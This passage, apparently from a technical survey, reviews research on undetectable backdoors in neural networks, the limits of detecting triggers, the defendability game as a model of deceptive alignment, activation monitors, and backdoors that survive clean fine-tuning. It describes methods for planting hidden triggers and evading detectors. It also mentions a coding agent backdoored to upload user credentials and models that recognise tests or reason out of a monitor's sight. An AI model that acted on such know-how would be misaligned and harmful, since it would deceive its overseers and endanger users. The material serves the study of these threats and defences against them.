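In the constructions above, an unlimited search of the weights could find evidence of the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues remove nearly all of this evidence by tampering with a first layer that compresses n input numbers into m. Their theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is a Gaussian matrix A that training does not change, whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. Training may otherwise set the later layers freely.

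The trainer picks a random vector z with entries of +1 or −1, then draws each row of A so that its inner product with z is almost zero. By linearity, A(x + z) ≈ Ax for every input x. The later layers do not magnify the difference too much, so the model's outputs on x and x + z are also almost the same.

Each row looks Gaussian, but the matrix as a whole does not exactly follow the honest distribution. Some matrices have more suitable vectors z than others, and this procedure draws them more often, in proportion to how many they have. The main step of the proof shows that this number varies little between matrices when m is much smaller than n, which gives the bound of roughly √(m/n) on the distance between the honest and doctored distributions.

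The theorem also bounds how much the key is worth. Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of the backdoor as the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient attacker without the key can achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the difference that the key guarantees. For a network with D layers, the strength is at least about

αᴰ·2^(n/m) / (√n·m^(½+ε)·γ^(D−1)).

Here α is the slope of the network's leaky ReLU units for negative inputs, γ limits how unevenly each later layer stretches distances, and ε is any positive constant.

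The distance bound is about 0.1 for a photograph of 150,528 numbers and a first layer with 1,505 outputs. The factor 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰, and dividing it by √(nm) gives a second bound of roughly 10²⁶. With the common setting α = 0.01, each layer can reduce this second bound by a factor of 100, so it stays above 1 for about twelve layers if γ is close to 1. These figures ignore constants. Lowering the distance bound to 0.01 would require the first layer to compress the photograph into about 15 numbers, which would leave the network little to learn from.

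An efficient test comes close to the distance bound, so the bound is nearly tight. The auditor adds up the squares of all the weights in A. Each row of a doctored matrix has almost no component along z, so the expected total is about m lower than for a clean matrix, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). In the photograph example, the difference is 7% of a standard deviation. If the same trainer supplied 200 models, each with its own doctored matrix, the expected combined total would be lower by a full standard deviation. The test's advantage on one model is small, but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

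The key also lets its holder produce a different input that the model treats as almost the same, whereas Snoogle in the earlier examples could change the model's decision. An attacker could use the key to make a harmful input pass as a harmless one, or the reverse. With the random vector z, the attacker cannot choose what the new input looks like. The trainer could also use the key legitimately, to prove who trained the model.

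Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on a network that compresses small pictures of clothing from 784 numbers to 256. A linear classifier on top of the network reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The experiment shows that such networks can learn and that the key works. But at this size √(m/n) is 0.57 and the strength formula gives less than 1 even without distortion from later layers, so the theorem guarantees little about this network.

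In a separate test on single matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the key brought the output to within about 10⁻¹⁰ of zero. The best of three methods that did not use the key left outputs 200 to 400 million times larger. These keys were too strong for the statistical guarantee to apply, although the researchers think it plausible that no efficient test could detect them.

### Attacks that do not need the key

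Bogdanov and colleagues introduced their measure of strength partly because the 2022 paper did not cover what an attacker could do without the key. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation that, for the Fourier-feature backdoor, an efficient attacker without the key can outperform someone who has it.

Someone without the key can try a few random vectors and find one that reverses the decision, as a rough calculation shows. For any vector v, the values g_i·v have a standard deviation equal to the length of v. The key has a length of at least 2, so a random vector of the same length shifts each cosine by a random amount, typically a couple of turns. The new score is almost unrelated to the old one, and its sign differs about half the time.

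The undetectability proof still holds, but the backdoor gives Snoogle little it could sell. The observation also weakens the paper's argument that nobody can certify robustness by reading the weights. That argument needs a robust honest model and a backdoored model that looks the same. If the honest Fourier network is already vulnerable to changes of this size, a certifier can correctly reject both.

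### Backdoors in trained image classifiers

Two papers from 2026 extend the sparse PCA idea to networks in practical use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start with a finished image classifier and alter only its last, fully connected layers. They replace selected columns w of the weight matrices with

w + η + ξs,

where η is Gaussian noise in every coordinate, s is a secret sparse direction and ξ is a random coefficient. They also optimise a faint pattern, which changes each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels. When the attacker adds it to an image, the earlier layers produce a signal along s, and the altered columns carry the signal to a class of the attacker's choice.

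A trained network has no known distribution to serve as a clean reference, so the researchers use the original network with the noise η but without the term ξs. Distinguishing this reference from the backdoored network is exactly the sparse PCA problem. By the theorem, any efficient test's advantage tends to zero as the layers become wider, provided that the variance of ξ is small enough relative to the noise. The theorem gives no rate, so it does not bound the advantage at any particular width.

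The researchers tested three architectures on three datasets, with ten random seeds each. These are some of the average results for small photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB):

| Images | Network | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: backdoored | Trigger works on original | Trigger works on backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
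| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 18.6% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 0.9% | 80.4% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 2.8% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 1.2% | 70.8% |

The backdoor here clearly gives its owner an advantage, since the same trigger pattern seldom works on the original network. Three published detectors did little better than guessing. The share of backdoored models they flagged differed from the share of clean reference models they flagged by an average of 12 percentage points.

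On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, adding only the noise changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but adding the backdoor lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about nine points. Measuring accuracy is therefore a simpler test, and a defender who knows what accuracy to expect could often use it to tell a backdoored network from one with only the noise. The vision transformers lost much less accuracy, so this test would be weaker for them. The large drops do not contradict the theorem, which describes the limit of very wide layers, but they show that some of the tested networks are far from that limit.

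In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) find the direction that best separates the model's internal representations of two classes, such as ships and trucks, rather than choosing a direction at random. They keep only its largest coordinates and add a layer that strengthens the network's response along it. They then merge this layer into the output layer, so the finished model has the same architecture as before. An optimised pattern pushes images of the source class along the chosen direction until the model assigns them to the target class.

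They tested 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair. The pattern worked on 85 to 100% of images in the backdoored models. It also worked on the unaltered models, with success rates from 0 to 96%:

| Network | Change of class | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: backdoored | Trigger works on clean | Trigger works on backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 98% | 98% | 19% | 96% |
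| ResNet-18 | Ship to truck | 94% | 91% | 33% | 93% |
| ResNet-18 | Background to debris (tissue) | 93% | 84% | 53% | 85% |
| Vision transformer | Basophil to eosinophil | 99% | 99% | 0% | 89% |
| Vision transformer | Car to truck | 95% | 94% | 91% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | Fat to background (tissue) | 94% | 94% | 96% | 100% |

In five of the 16 cases, the pattern already succeeded at least 80% of the time without a backdoor. The key is useful for some pairs of classes but adds almost nothing for others.

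Eggen and colleagues do not prove that their backdoors are undetectable. The sparse PCA proof needs a random direction, and a defender could estimate theirs from the model itself. They conjecture that detection is still impractical, because trained weights already vary strongly in many directions and an extra one could look like a learned feature. Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method, flagged none of the 16 backdoors, but this result covers only one detector and does not relate detection to any problem that researchers believe to be hard.

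An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a transformer language model by editing its weights directly. Eggen and colleagues note, however, that the cryptographic construction they cite is not fully undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

### What counts as a clean model

Each result compares the backdoored model with a particular kind of honest one:

| Construction | Networks covered | Clean reference | Basis for undetectability | What the key does |
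|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One layer of random cosines | The same network with honest random numbers | Worst-case lattice problems | Reverses a decision |
| Random ReLU units (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One layer of random ReLU units | The same network with honest random numbers | Planted clique, through sparse PCA | Turns rejections into approvals |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Any network, after obfuscation | An obfuscated honest network | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | Switches to another program |
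| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | The same network with an honest first layer | Statistical, with no hardness assumption | Finds a different input with nearly the same output |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | The trained network with added noise | Planted clique, through sparse PCA | Sends images to a chosen class |
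| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and vision transformer | The trained network | Conjecture | Sends images of one class to another |

The choice of reference matters because a detector only has to be right about models that people release. Choudhary and colleagues argue that their noisy reference is fair because it makes almost the same predictions as the original network, so any sound detector should classify it as clean. A detector that cannot distinguish it from the backdoored model must then classify the backdoored model as clean too. In their tests, the noisy and original networks agreed on 97.2% to nearly 100% of images.

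Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy weights no longer come from a naturally occurring distribution. If the added noise is recognisable, a platform could reject every model that contains it. This would wrongly reject the clean references too, but honest developers have little reason to publish such models. A customer with a trusted copy of the original weights could also detect the alteration by direct comparison. The theorem does not rule out either defence, because both reject the reference along with the backdoored model. Refusing obfuscated networks works the same way, but does more harm if honest developers obfuscate theirs to protect private data.

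Frozen random layers are a more natural point of comparison, but most modern networks don't have them, because developers usually start with random weights and then train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive this training.

Thus none of the proofs compares an ordinary deep network that has a hidden trigger, with every layer trained, to the network that the same training would have produced without tampering. Such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, and Eggen and colleagues note that finding one is an open problem.

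### The assumptions in late 2026

Proving any of the hardness assumptions behind these results would also prove that P does not equal NP, which is the central open problem in complexity theory. Some of these assumptions have more evidence behind them than others.

The assumption that lattice problems are hard has the strongest support. New encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers depend on it, and cryptographers examined it closely during standardisation. Bogdanov and colleagues still relied on it in July 2026 and noted that breaking it would have consequences throughout modern computing. If lattice problems turned out to be easy, their backdoor would remain just as hard to detect, because that guarantee is statistical, but people without the key might be able to find pairs of inputs as close as the key holder's. An efficient attack on continuous LWE would let auditors detect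 the Fourier-feature backdoor.

The planted clique problem concerns a random network of n points in which each pair is connected with probability one half. Someone may have secretly chosen k points and connected them all to each other, and the task is to tell whether they did. In a network of 10,000 points, groups of about 20 fully connected points arise by chance, so a planted group of 50 is identifiable in principle. No known polynomial-time algorithm detects groups much smaller than √n, which is 100 here. In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues described the problem as widely believed to be intractable in this range.

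This assumption protects an attacker less than the lattice assumption does. An exhaustive search for small connected groups takes about n^(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. The conjecture also implies only that a test's advantage tends to zero, not that it becomes negligible. Choudhary and colleagues add that known subexponential-time algorithms for sparse PCA rule out a negligible bound for their backdoor.

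Indistinguishability obfuscation was long speculative, but in 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build it from better-established assumptions. Their 2022 version relies partly on the hardness of solving noisy linear equations modulo a large prime, a problem related to noisy parity. A large quantum computer would break another of its assumptions, which concerns certain algebraic groups.

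Long-standing hardness hypotheses can fail. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two of them. The first was that checking whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero (3SUM) takes essentially n² time. The second was that finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points (all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP) takes essentially n³ time. The new algorithms reduce the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

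These hypotheses are not cryptographic. Both problems already had polynomial-time algorithms, and the dispute was only about the exact exponent. The security of the backdoors depends on there being no polynomial-time algorithm, so the refutation does not affect it directly. The refutation is still a reason for caution about planted clique, because much of the evidence that it is hard is also that nobody has found a faster algorithm. An efficient algorithm for planted clique would leave the random ReLU and noise-masked backdoors without security proofs. If it extended to sparse PCA, it could also give auditors a working test for both backdoors.

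## Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A bank that cannot tell whether Snoogle's classifier has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular application is a trigger. Christiano and colleagues studied this task as a game. The attacker may change the model in any way. The defender sees the whole model and one input, and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

### The defendability game

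The models in the game are functions that answer 0 or 1 on inputs of n bits. The original and backdoored functions must both come from a fixed class F, such as linear classifiers with a given number of features. A round has four moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D produces the trigger x*.
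3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It is valid if f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), while f* and f differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender accepts or rejects the pair.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if the f* they receive is invalid. The defender can read the function, draw more inputs from D and evaluate the function on them. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

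Because x* comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, the defender cannot recognise it from the input alone. Many practical filters examine only the input. *SpecGuard* (2026) tested one called ONION, which removes each token in turn and measures how much less surprising the text becomes. On four types of trigger, ONION scored between 0.226 and 0.794, where 0.5 is chance, and it did best on a rare inserted token. A simpler filter, which measures how surprising the whole input is, scored at least 0.788 on all four. These triggers were therefore still somewhat unusual text, unlike x* in the game, where neither filter could beat chance.

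The random draw also leaves out Snoogle's signed applications, which the attacker designs and which would almost never occur by chance. The theorems about the game therefore do not directly cover the signature backdoor.

### Why the trigger must be random

An attacker who could choose everything at once would always win. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a class of 2ⁿ very simple functions over equally likely inputs. Each function outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others.

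If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, they could let f answer 1 only on x*, and f* answer 1 only on some other random input. The two functions would differ on only two inputs out of 2ⁿ, and the attacker would in effect have removed a backdoor that was already in f. In both the clean and backdoored cases, the defender would see a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, so no strategy could win more than half the time.

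In the actual game, the attacker must commit to f before the trigger is drawn. Then f almost certainly returns 0 on the trigger, so f* must return 1 there, and only one function in the class does. The defender can therefore win nearly every round by rejecting whenever the function returns 1 on the given input.

### Retraining and voting

When the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on ε and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F. The VC dimension is the size d of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in all 2ᵈ ways. Rules of the form "approve if income exceeds t" have VC dimension 1. Such rules can either approve or reject any single applicant, but none approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. A linear classifier with 99 features and an adjustable threshold has VC dimension 100.

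Christiano and colleagues prove that some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker. They also prove that, for any given defender, some attacker limits the defender's probability of winning to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or ½, whichever is larger. Defence therefore succeeds when ε is small compared with 1/d.

The defender tries to predict what the original function would output on the given input. They draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs, label them with the suspect model, train a new predictor on these labelled inputs and run it on the given input. They repeat this with fresh samples and reject if most of the predictions differ from the suspect model's output. Each sample must be large enough to learn from, but small enough that it will probably miss every input on which f and f* differ.

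Suppose the loan classifier is linear with d = 100, and the backdoor changes one decision in 100,000. Each retraining then uses 20,000 applications. The chance that an altered decision contaminates a sample is at most 20,000 × 10⁻⁵, or 20%. A predictor trained on an uncontaminated sample has an average error of at most 0.5%. With 2,000 votes, the chance that a quarter or more come from contaminated samples is less than 1 in 20,000. The defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. Most of the remaining 1.5% allows for applications that are hard to predict even from uncontaminated samples, which voting cannot fix. No defender can guarantee winning more than about 99.95% of the time.

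The attacker does best with a set of inputs for which the class contains every possible labelling. The attacker labels these inputs at random to get f, then flips only the trigger's label. Every labelling was equally likely, so the defender has no reason to prefer one over another. With d = 100, this attacker can reduce any defender to guessing once ε reaches about 1%.

Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, though they are harder to find by sending random requests. A low ε forces the attacker to add an odd exception to an otherwise regular function, and retraining smooths it away. But in large networks the backdoor must be extremely rare for the guarantee to help, because the VC dimension d of a ReLU network is typically at least about as large as its number of weights. With d = 7 billion, the guarantee beats guessing only if the backdoor fires on fewer than about one input in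 210 billion. The trigger that needs 30 secret features at once fires on one in a billion, which is too often for the guarantee to apply.

This defender learns the model's normal behaviour and needs no examples of triggers, whereas the defender in Kaneko's theorem reconstructs the trigger rule from labelled examples.

Retraining is also not the only option. The defender can draw a single function h at random from the class, with probability proportional to

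P(h)·exp(−m·|h − f′|),

where f′ is the suspect function, |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two disagree, P is a fixed starting distribution and m controls how closely h must follow f′. The defender rejects if h and f′ disagree on the given input. Replacing f with f* changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), so the attacker has limited influence on the answer. With a suitable P, the guarantee is weaker than that of voting only by a logarithmic factor.

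Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising for real models, because a defender might approximate it by slightly randomising the suspect model's weights instead of training from scratch. They also hope it could reveal unusual behaviour in f itself.

### Detectors that assume nothing about the attacker

The voting defence depends on the restrictions the game places on the attacker. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) asked what a detector can do if it must work against every data-poisoning attack.

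Pichler and colleagues consider a developer who trains a model on N examples. Either all the examples come from a clean distribution, or a fixed share comes from a distribution that the attacker chooses. The detector must decide which, given the trained model and some extra clean examples. They proved their result for a detector that also sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. If there are infinitely many possible examples, this detector can do no better than guess for some choices of clean and poisoned distributions, even though the two distributions barely overlap. The original detector has less information, so it cannot do better either.

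If the number of possible examples is finite, detection requires a minimum amount of training data. These are the minimums for an error rate of 10%, when the total variation distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is at least 0.999:

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10^6.35 | at least 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10^13.51 | at least 10⁵ |
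| Adult (census records) | 10^21.86 | at least 10⁹ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256^784 | at least 10^942 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 256^3072 | at least 10^3697 |

Suppose every possible example is equally likely to appear in clean data, and an attacker draws poisoned examples from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of the possibilities. The poisoned data look just like clean data until examples start to repeat, which takes about the square root of the number the attacker can draw from. Repeats appear this early for the same reason that shared birthdays are common in small groups. The number of examples needed to detect the poisoning therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of possible examples. Real datasets may contain far fewer than needed, since even MNIST has only 70,000 images.

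Pichler and colleagues also showed how an attacker can adapt to a known detector. Their detector projected two-dimensional data onto a fixed line and tested whether the projected values had the expected distribution. The attacker moved about half of 150 training examples and reversed their labels without changing the expected distribution of the projected values. The test did not flag the poisoned data (p = 0.24), although the data changed the classifier's decision boundary.

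The impossibility result also applies to deciding whether a single input contains a trigger. If clean and backdoored cases are equally common and there are infinitely many possible examples, no universal trigger detector can guarantee better-than-chance accuracy.

This does not contradict the voting theorem, because the two attackers face different restrictions. In the defendability game, the attacker must choose from a class with limited VC dimension, leave nearly all answers unchanged and accept a trigger chosen at random. In the hypothesis-testing problem, the attacker's data only have to differ enough from the clean data. The table's figures are also pessimistic for real images, because they cover every possible grid of pixels, and almost all of those look like static. A detector with a model of what digits look like could need far less data.

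Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in particular settings. They conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the data or the attacker, and note that much published work does not. They also criticise most published evaluations for testing only backdoored models, which leaves the false alarm rate on clean models unknown.

These limits are statistical, so more computing power does not help. A defender who has the weights but no specific input to examine can also face a computational obstacle when looking for a trigger. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers triggers that consist of fixed pixel values in a given part of an image. The problem is to decide whether some such patch makes a ReLU network assign every image that carries it to a chosen class. The paper proves that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains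 NP and that most complexity theorists believe is larger. A proposed solution to an NP problem is easy to check, but checking a proposed patch means ruling out an exception among all possible images. Completeness describes the worst case, so the problem may be much easier for most networks.

### Defenders with limited time

Christiano and colleagues use a predictor in the voting proof that can take exponential time. They call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy can reach any confidence 1 − δ, as long as ε is below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ.

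Every class that is efficiently learnable is also efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable, in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense, if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find a rule that very likely has a low error rate, for any function in the class and any distribution of inputs. The defender uses this algorithm in place of the slow predictor and takes slightly more than 200·ln(1/δ) votes, or about 920 for 99% confidence. Any such algorithm will do, so parity functions are efficiently defendable because Gaussian elimination can learn them, even though gradient training has difficulty learning them.

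The converse is false, at least if programs can consult a random oracle, an idealised public source that returns a fixed random bit for each query. Consider 2ⁿ functions, each with its own key. Given an input, each function queries the oracle with its key and that input, and returns the resulting bit. A fast learner cannot predict the functions' outputs on new inputs. But any two of the functions almost certainly differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a valid f*, and the defender wins by always accepting.

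A defence that works only because no attack exists is not very interesting, so Christiano and colleagues enlarge the class by letting each function make an exception for one input. The enlarged class is still too hard to learn, and it gives the attacker valid backdoors. However, the defender can read the exception in the function's description and check whether it applies to the given input.

This example is artificial, and Christiano and colleagues know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Polynomial-size Boolean formulas are one candidate. They are not efficiently learnable if finding cube roots modulo certain large numbers is hard, but nobody has determined whether they are efficiently defendable.

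### Circuits that cannot be defended

Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is too expressive for any efficient defence, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

The attack uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. In a puncturable version, whoever holds the key K can make a punctured key for any input x*. The punctured key gives the correct output on every input except x*, and the function's value at x* still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. One-way functions are enough to build a puncturable pseudorandom function.

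The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with key K. After learning x*, the attacker builds f*, an obfuscated circuit that contains the punctured key and a stored wrong answer for x*. The two functions differ only on x*, one of 2ⁿ possible inputs.

The proof gets from the clean pair to the backdoored pair in three steps, none of which an efficient defender can notice:

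1. In the clean case, the defender sees f and a random input. This input might as well be x*, because the attacker chose f before the draw.
2. Now replace f with an obfuscated circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x*. The new circuit gives the same answer as f on every input, so no efficient test can tell the obfuscated versions apart.
3. Finally, reverse the stored answer, which turns the circuit into f*. A defender who noticed this could tell the right answer for x* from the wrong one with only the punctured key, which would break the pseudorandom function.

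No polynomial-time defender can therefore do more than negligibly better than guessing. The obstacle is entirely computational. If n = 128 and a million bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class, the VC dimension is at most a million, so by the voting theorem a defender with unlimited time would lose less than once in 10³¹ rounds.

The theorem shows that no defence works for all circuits, but it does not apply to every smaller class. Its example is also far from a useful model, since even the clean function is obfuscated and outputs random-looking bits. A bank that refuses obfuscated models would never face this attack. Kaneko adds that the barrier does not arise when the trigger rule enters a model only through labels, because the attacker does not choose the function directly.

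### Reading how the model reached its answer

For decision trees, a defender can recognise a trigger without retraining. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and returns the answer stored at the leaf it reaches. Christiano and colleagues show that the defender only has to count the tests applied to an input. If there are too many, the input is probably a trigger.

The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely. A leaf at the end of a path with k different questions then receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of the inputs. Suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the backdoored tree. Its path through both trees involves at most a + b different questions, so at least a share 2^−(a+b) of inputs reach the same two leaves. The trees disagree on all of these inputs, which means that

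2^−(a+b) ≤ ε.

If ε is tiny, at least one of the two leaves must be deep. It is almost always the one in the backdoored tree, because the attacker chose the original tree before the random draw, and a tree with s leaves sends at most a share δ of inputs to leaves that each receive a share of δ/s or less.

For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a target of 99% confidence, the defender rejects any input whose path contains 17 or more different questions. This works against every backdoor with ε below 10⁻¹⁰ and requires only one run of the tree and no additional examples. In the published version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues note that learning algorithms can also defend decision trees, because a defender who has the tree can query it freely. But these algorithms need many queries.

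Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, since it relies on how the function computed its answer. An obvious extension to Boolean formulas, which are built from AND and OR gates, is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula for which this fails. With four input bits, the original function is "x₃ and x₄", and the backdoored one is

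((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

where ∨ means "or" and writing two terms side by side means "and". Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, so the formulas disagree only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1 and x₄ is 0. The same pattern extends to n bits, where the trigger is a single input out of 2ⁿ.

In the multiplied-out formula, the trigger is easy to notice because it switches on a term that is 1 only when the first n − 1 bits are all 1. In the nested formula, the intermediate results are often 1 just because xₙ is 1. Every gate receives every possible combination of inputs at least one eighth of the time, so the trigger produces nothing unusual at any single gate, only an unusual pattern across all of them. A defender might therefore have to rewrite a formula before inspecting it, and Christiano and colleagues leave open how to do this in general.

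### How far the analogy with deceptive alignment goes

Christiano and colleagues designed the game partly as a model of deceptive alignment. D stands for the training distribution, f for a fully cooperative model, f* for a deceptively aligned one, and x* for an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Run-time detection suits this case because developers can monitor a model or change it after training.

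They consider the random trigger the main flaw in the analogy with deceptive alignment, where no attacker has to make a backdoor work for a randomly drawn input. The conditions for bad behaviour would instead come from the model's architecture and training.

This is a particular problem for the voting defence. Retraining works in the game because a fresh sample will probably miss a randomly chosen exception. But if ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, similar training could produce the same deception again. The new models would then give the same output as the suspect model on the trigger, and the vote would accept that output. Christiano and colleagues have similar doubts about other methods that replace the model with a more typical one, though they consider drawing h at random somewhat more promising.

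A mechanistic defence might carry over better. A deceptive model needs some internal process for working out whether it is in training. If a defender could identify that process and detect when it behaves unusually, they would not need to assume anything about how the trigger arose. So far, the depth test for decision trees is one of very few mechanistic defences with a proof.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a punctured pseudorandom function inside an obfuscated circuit. Christiano and colleagues think it much more plausible that a trained network could hide a trigger because trained networks are hard to understand.

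Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they have access to the training data and the whole training process. In the circuit construction, anyone with the original key K could compute the correct answer for x* and compare it with the model's answer. Records of training might similarly help a developer find a deceptive model's trigger. Christiano and colleagues offer this as an analogy rather than a theorem, and propose studying versions of the game in which the defender learns how the function was made.

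### Interpretability as of December 2026

A mechanistic defence for language models would require tools that can identify what a network is computing. For several years, researchers tried to build them by breaking networks down into understandable parts. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from complete reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic on December 3, 2026. The team, which had mainly aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks fully, now favours research that could help with safety within 18 months.

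Models can do some of their reasoning without writing it down, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. A monitor that reads only the model's text could therefore miss the step at which the model recognises a trigger. Anthropic's team is working on monitors that read the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input.

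One way to read activations is to translate them into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in text and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. A defender against deceptive alignment would need to detect something similar, because a model that behaves well only during tests must have some way of recognising them.

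Automated auditors with this tool also did better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and they could succeed without seeing its training data. However, training rewards the two copies for accurate reconstruction, not for truthful descriptions. Partly for this reason, the researchers checked their audit findings with other methods, and they offer no guarantee like the one for decision trees. According to Lindsey, tools that turn activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

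## Removing a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger

A developer who cannot rely on a monitor to catch triggers may try to remove the hidden behaviour before deployment, but usually has to do so without knowing the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on a benchmark of poisoned language models. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

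### What clean training changes

The simplest approach is to continue training on clean data. Suppose a coding assistant writes insecure code only when a request contains a secret phrase, and its developer fine-tunes it on thousands of ordinary requests with sound answers. None of these requests contains the phrase, so the training loss does not depend on how the model responds to it. Training can change the hidden behaviour only as a side effect of changing weights that the model uses both with and without the phrase.

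Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimated this side effect for a single training step. Their backdoor loss, L_bd, is low when the model reliably produces the hidden behaviour on triggers. If G_bd is the gradient of this loss, G_cl is the gradient of the loss on clean data and η is the learning rate, then

L_bd after the step ≈ L_bd before the step − η·(G_bd · G_cl).

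The step weakens the backdoor if the inner product of the two gradients is negative, strengthens it if the product is positive, and has no effect on it if the product is zero. The gradients change during training, so the formula cannot predict the result of a long run.

The researchers planted a backdoor in three agents that fix software bugs. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials. They then played the part of an unsuspecting developer and fine-tuned the agents for 3,000 updates on clean records of solved tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated this with a "persistent" version of each backdoored model, which the attacker had adjusted before release. The figures show how often the trigger worked:

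| Parameters | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Persistent version, after fine-tuning | Persistent version, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning had almost no further effect. Each figure comes from 100 triggers, so changes of one or two points are not meaningful. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the success rate of triggers placed as early as possible in the session rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could also be chance.

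The adjustment before release strengthened the backdoor and changed the inner product of the gradients from negative to slightly positive. The attacker needed only similar records from other tasks, not the developer's data. Zhan and colleagues also compared models with similar gradient compatibility but backdoors of different initial strength. After clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%.

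Two failed variants of the adjustment produced backdoors that fired on 87% and 99% of clean inputs. Clean fine-tuning removed both within its first pass through the data. Fast removal is expected when clean examples directly contradict the hidden behaviour, but both variants also had strongly or moderately unfavourable gradients, so the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

### A network that gradient descent cannot change

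In theory, an attacker can eliminate even the side effects. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for any network N of depth d, there is a network N′ of depth d + 1 that gives the same output on every input and is only a constant factor larger. The gradient of N′ is exactly zero for every loss function of its outputs, so gradient descent has no effect on it.

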